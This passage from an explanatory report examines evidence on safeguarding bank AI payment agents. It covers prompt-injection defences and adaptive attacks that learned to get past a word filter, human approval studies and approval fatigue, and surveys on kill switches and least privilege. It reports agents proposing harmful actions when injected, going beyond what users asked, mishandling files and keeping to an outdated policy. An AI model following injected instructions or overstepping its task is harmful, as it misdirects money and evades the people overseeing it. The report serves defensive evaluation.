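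Yin shows that two defences can both stop every attack for very different reasons. In a separate test with 50 invented scenarios, one defence combined a warning in the agent's instructions with a filter for suspicious words. It stopped all the attacks, but also all 20 legitimate actions. The other defence combined recorded confirmations with limits on each action's contents. It stopped all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions. Under this second defence, the model still proposed the harmful action about half the time, so it was the limits that stopped those attacks.

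Yin then let the attacker learn from each failure. Over seven rounds, the share of attacks that got past the word filter on its own rose from 20% to 83%, but none got past the confirmation requirement or the warning on its own. Yin predicts that a stronger attack would defeat the warning. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't show it.

Fixed sets of attacks have the same weakness, because a defence can do well on them and fail on new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead. In tests on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of the standard attacks to zero, but it also reduced useful work by 35 percentage points. The generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking.

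*AutoDojo* also offers some support for giving agents narrow tasks, as BNY did with its address checks. In the banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user let the agent choose what to do, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the task. These groups were small, but most of the other areas and defences showed the same pattern.

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that current benchmarks can create a "false sense of security". The benchmark tasks are mostly simple and rarely depend on what the agent finds along the way, so a defence can score well by refusing broadly. Payment repair is harder because the agent has to read something an outsider wrote to find the new account number.

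### Do people catch what the rules miss?

A payee rule that sends every new account number to an officer is only as effective as the officer's check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this kind of supervision on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

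One group was asked to approve every action and let through 40% of the seven excessive ones. For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions, and people were asked only about the other ten. This group let through 46%, so fewer requests didn't make people more careful. A third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

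These rates probably overstate how often a payments officer would miss a false account number. The first group spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or eight seconds each, with no real money at stake. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, so approving it may not have been a mistake, whereas approving a false account number always is. The comparison with the third group is the weaker of the two, because Yan assigned some late recruits to that group without randomising. Still, the experiment shows that an approval step can let through a large share of unwanted actions even when the person sees a plain description of each one.

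Yan's study can't show what happens at high volume, because 18 requests is too few. The best evidence on volume comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper links to the hundreds of requests a session could otherwise produce. In 31, including some of the same 80, the request didn't make clear what the action would do.

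The paper studied only failures, so it can't show how often people approve harmful actions, but it does show how too many requests can end human review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a bank shouldn't treat them as proof that an agent should have more freedom.

None of these studies observed bank staff or varied the number of approvals while keeping everything else the same. The proposal to send an officer 19 payments a day instead of 960 therefore rests mainly on arithmetic about time, which doesn't establish how many false account numbers the officer would catch among the 19.

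### What surveys say about readiness

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April. Respondents chose from four options the area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. About 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches comes from a misreading that combines these two figures.

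Every respondent had to name a weakest area, even those at well-prepared banks. A respondent whose bank had a tested kill switch might still rank it last of the four areas, and one whose bank had none might be more worried about reporting. The survey also counted people, several of whom could work for the same bank. Yet American Banker's headline presented the result as a finding about 72% of banks, and Wolters Kluwer (2026) said in its own press release that the 34% had no kill-switch protocols. The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that many bankers see stopping and reporting a failure as weak points.

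In the same survey, 34% named automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, as the greatest human risk to their AI safety efforts. This is consistent with the worry that approvals become a formality, but the survey measured concern, not how often reviewers defer.

SANS Institute's *2026 ITDR Report* (2026), a survey across industries, found that 68% of organisations detect attacks on logins and other identities within 24 hours, but only 55% contain them in that time. Even organisations that contain an attack within 24 hours may be too slow for a payment agent, because an agent making 20 payments a minute could make 28,800 in that period.

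### Do broad permissions cause more incidents?

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) supports least privilege. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. Teleport, which sells identity and access controls, commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research. In December 2025, Eleven conducted telephone interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees in seven industries.

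The definitions are loose. "AI in infrastructure" includes agents, but also chat tools for searching company knowledge and systems that detect security incidents. An incident counts even if the organisation only suspects that AI was involved. Overall, 35% reported a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one.

The group with limited access was also small. About 70% of respondents said that their AI had more access than a person would get for the same work. If these are the organisations with the 76% incident rate, the overall rate should be:

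0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% ≈ 58%

This is close to the reported total of 59%, so the other group probably had about 60 organisations, around ten of which reported an incident.

The 59-point gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that broad access caused the incidents. An organisation that uses AI more heavily is likely to grant it more access and to have more opportunities for something to go wrong. An incident may also have prompted a company to review its permissions and discover that they were too broad. The same person reported both the access and the incidents, so someone who had just dealt with an incident may have judged the access more harshly.

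The survey also found that organisations confident in their use of AI had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Heavier use of AI could explain both this gap and the earlier one, so neither establishes what causes incidents.

Teleport still says on its website that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". Its chief executive stresses in TechRadar's *AI agents are creating a major security blind spot in financial services* that finance has the highest incident rate of any sector. Finance does rank first in the survey, at 84%, but the likely reason given there is earlier adoption, not weaker security. The survey had 205 respondents in seven industries, so the finance figure may rest on only about 30 interviews.

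Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), a much larger survey by another security vendor, ranks financial services seventh of 14 sectors for identity-related breaches, with 71% reporting one in the past year. It counts breaches whether or not AI was involved, so it doesn't contradict Teleport's findings, but it gives no sign that finance is unusually bad at controlling access in general.

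The controlled tests are a better reason to limit permissions than the 4.5-fold figure, because the researchers changed the limits and kept the agent the same. Even without that figure, a bank knows that an agent without access to the supplier register can't change it.

### Incidents at financial firms

Reuters' sources said that no bank had suffered an incident like the one in July, but versions of the report word this differently. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* says that no banks had been affected, while cash.ch's *Insider*, a German version, says that no large financial institutions had been targets of similar attacks. The German wording leaves out smaller banks, and neither statement covers ordinary mistakes, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

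A bank may also fail to recognise an incident. For example, if an agent makes a wrong payment using a clerk's login, the bank may correct it as the clerk's error. Banks also have little reason to publicise mistakes that they can fix quietly. Most banks still have a person release outgoing payments, so their agents have had few chances to misdirect money. An absence of incidents under human approval is therefore poor evidence about agents that can pay without it.

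Even a complete record showing no incidents would leave much uncertainty. Suppose a bank runs 140 agents, about as many as BNY had in April, for a year without a serious incident. By the same rule as for the attack tests, the true rate could still be about 3/140, or 2% per agent per year, which is three serious incidents a year at that bank. The uncertainty is greater if the agents share a model and therefore its flaws.

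Deloitte's *Banking on trust* says that the annual number of reported AI incidents in financial services rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. The figure covers all AI, not just agents, and use of AI grew quickly over the same period, so incidents per system may have risen or fallen.

Some disclosed cases involve customers' agents that banks have been blocking. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, suggests that the broker blocks so few agents because few people use them for their finances yet. The low number may therefore reflect low demand more than good agent behaviour.

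Guda and colleagues give the most detailed account of an institution's own agents. The identity-checking system they describe resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day. Its problems included agents that kept applying an outdated policy, and service accounts with far more permissions than the agents' tasks needed. The lender, which the paper doesn't name, discovered its most consequential failures through internal audit rather than simulated attacks. A bank that tests its agents only with prompt injections would miss failures like the outdated policy, which involved no attacker and broke no permission limit.
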